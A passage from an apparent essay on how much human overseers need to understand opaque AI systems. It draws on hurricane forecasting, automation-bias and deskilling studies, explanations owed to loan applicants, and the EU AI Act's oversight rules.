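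The forecasters don't know how it does this. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry says of such models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," and the same goes for wrong forecasts. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admits this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable", but they still use the model. In October 2026, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

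But these operators know a great deal about hurricanes. Individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next, so specialists decide which ones best fit a given storm and blend them. They also look at live data from aircraft and satellites. For Isaias, the centre's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did. The forecasters' success is evidence that people can do without understanding the model, but it is little evidence about whether they could do without understanding the domain.

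### When conditions change

A system's record covers only the conditions in which it was used, and a method can stop working when those conditions change, as the navy's cure for scurvy did. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

People who have stopped thinking about the advice may not notice if it becomes less accurate. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

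A reliabilist can reply that this calls for monitoring rather than insight. If a system's error rate rises from 5% to 15%, anyone who counts the errors will soon notice. Counting works less well when the failure affects only a few cases. Suppose a factory uses the system to check 100 pumps a month, five of them on a hot-water line, and hotter water makes it wrong about three of those five. Its errors rise from about five a month to about eight. The monthly count already varies by about two through chance, so the rise could go unnoticed for months. An engineer who understands cavitation would expect trouble as soon as the water got hotter.

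Monitoring also requires knowing the outcomes. Forecasters can see within days where a hurricane went, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

### Noticing errors

Some errors are obvious to anyone who knows the subject. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. The drivers could see what was wrong without knowing anything about neural networks.

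People pay less attention as a system improves. Buijsman describes a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate put in less time and effort, and did worse, than those whose system was 75% accurate. People can also trust a good system too little. Buijsman also describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They got 53.9% of their final answers right, compared with 55.5% for people without the system. In both studies, the system's accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of the final decisions.

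One answer is to take the person out of the decision. If a system is right about 99 of every 100 pumps, an engineer who catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 1% of its good recommendations will, on average, fix one error in every 200 pumps and introduce about two. The engineer may still be useful if some mistakes do more harm than others. Stopping a healthy pump might waste an hour, while missing a failing one could flood the building, so catching half the missed failures may justify several needless stops.

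On average, explanations add little benefit beyond the advice itself, so they are also not an obvious remedy. Buijsman thinks better ones would help, and cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make the advice easy to check reduced overreliance. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a middle position, arguing that opacity matters insofar as it threatens a model's performance in new settings or the joint decisions of clinicians and machines. That seems a sensible test because it requires evidence of harm in a particular use instead of treating opacity as a fault in itself.

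### Reasons owed to other people

A person who is refused a loan may want to know why, even if the bank's system is nearly always right. Buijsman collects several arguments that such people are owed reasons, and two of them would still apply if the system became more accurate. Kate Vredenburgh holds that these people need explanations to argue for their own interests and to challenge mistakes. Seth Lazar thinks that those who use AI to exercise power over others need explanations to do so legitimately.

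Defenders of opaque systems reply that human decisions are opaque too, since people often make up their reasons afterwards and we accept those reasons. Durán and Jongsma add that patients need a doctor who can discuss the treatments and their risks, which a doctor can do without explaining the algorithm. This argument is weaker for loan applicants, who can't refuse a decision the way patients can refuse a treatment.

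Current explanations also probably wouldn't give people what they are owed. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the usual methods often can't guide a person's future actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support blame. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that would justify the act. They think post hoc methods are supposed to reveal the first kind but provide the second at most. A bank that told an applicant "your income is too low" might be giving a good reason for refusal that played no part in its decision.

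Buijsman's solution is to avoid AI systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, and to let people make decisions that they can explain without mentioning the AI. For example, a bank could use an opaque system to look for errors in an application's documents, while a loan officer decides on grounds that the applicant can dispute. The officer would then need to understand lending, whereas they could follow a system's recommendation to refuse without that insight.

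### Doctors who got used to AI

Even operators who start with the necessary skill may lose it. In a 2025 paper in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then did some colonoscopies with it and some without.

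The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI could have caused the fall. The researchers did not assign patients at random to have a colonoscopy with or without AI, and the patients without it in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The researchers adjusted for some differences, such as age and sex, and the fall remained. But the centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, and busier doctors may have searched less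 carefully. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have fallen into the habit of waiting for the system to mark something, which could be easier to reverse. The study did not test whether their detection rate recovered.

If the system is always available and finds more adenomas than doctors do, the loss may not matter, just as few people now need to do long division. The loss does matter if the system fails, or if doctors are supposed to catch what it misses. Explanations might not help much, because these doctors already knew what adenomas are, and spotting one on video is more like the mechanic's ear for cavitation than like knowing why water boils at low pressure. Regular work without the system seems more likely to preserve that kind of skill, though this study didn't test it.

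### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "High-risk" covers many systems used in hiring, credit, medical devices and the safety of public water supplies, among other areas. A monitor for an ordinary factory pump would probably fall outside it. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

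- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule it, in a particular case
- stop it safely

Organisations that use such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI's role.

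The Act came into force in August 2024. Most of its rules for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Most of the list is about understanding the model, mainly its limits. An overseer could meet much of it by learning how to switch a system off and that it is unreliable on hot-water pumps. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to be able to do the job without the system. But the power to overrule a recommendation is of little use to someone who can't tell when it is wrong, and a list of known limits won't cover a failure nobody has seen before. The Act's competence requirement could fill this gap if organisations take it to mean knowledge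 of the domain, which overseers need to detect unexpected errors.

The medical debate has reached roughly the same position. A review of the arguments, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

### When insight is worth the time it takes

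How much an operator needs to understand depends on how often they must act alone, whether they can check the advice, and how long the subject takes to learn.

| Operator | Acts without the system | Can check the advice | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a pump monitor | During every outage | Usually, by inspecting the pump | Days for the common faults |
| Hurricane forecaster | Rarely, as there are other models | Yes, against other models and then the storm | Years, already spent |
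| Doctor doing colonoscopies | When the AI is unavailable | Can check what it marks, but not easily what it misses | Years already spent, plus regular practice |
| General physician facing a rare disease | Wherever no such system is in use | Partly, with more tests | Too high to learn every rare disease |
| Loan officer | Seldom | Poorly, as refused applicants never get to repay | Moderate |

The engineer's case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the engineer makes 1,000 decisions a year and the system is down for 2% of them. If a week's course on pumps raised the engineer's unaided accuracy from 70% to 90%, it would prevent four mistakes a year during outages (20 × 0.2). If each mistake costs $5,000, that saves $20,000 a year, probably more than the course costs. If the system were down for only one decision in 1,000, the same course would save $1,000 a year, and the factory would have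 to justify the course by the errors the engineer caught while the system was running.

The general physician can't learn every rare disease, so it is more useful to know when to call a specialist and which test would show that the system is wrong. Understanding lending is more useful to the loan officer than the rarity of system outages would suggest, because the officer can't rely on outcomes to reveal mistakes and owes applicants a reason.

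Not everyone in an organisation needs to understand the subject equally well. A factory could train two engineers thoroughly in how pumps fail and teach the other staff when to call them. That works as long as the other staff can recognise a case the system might get wrong, and one of the two engineers is on shift when it comes up.
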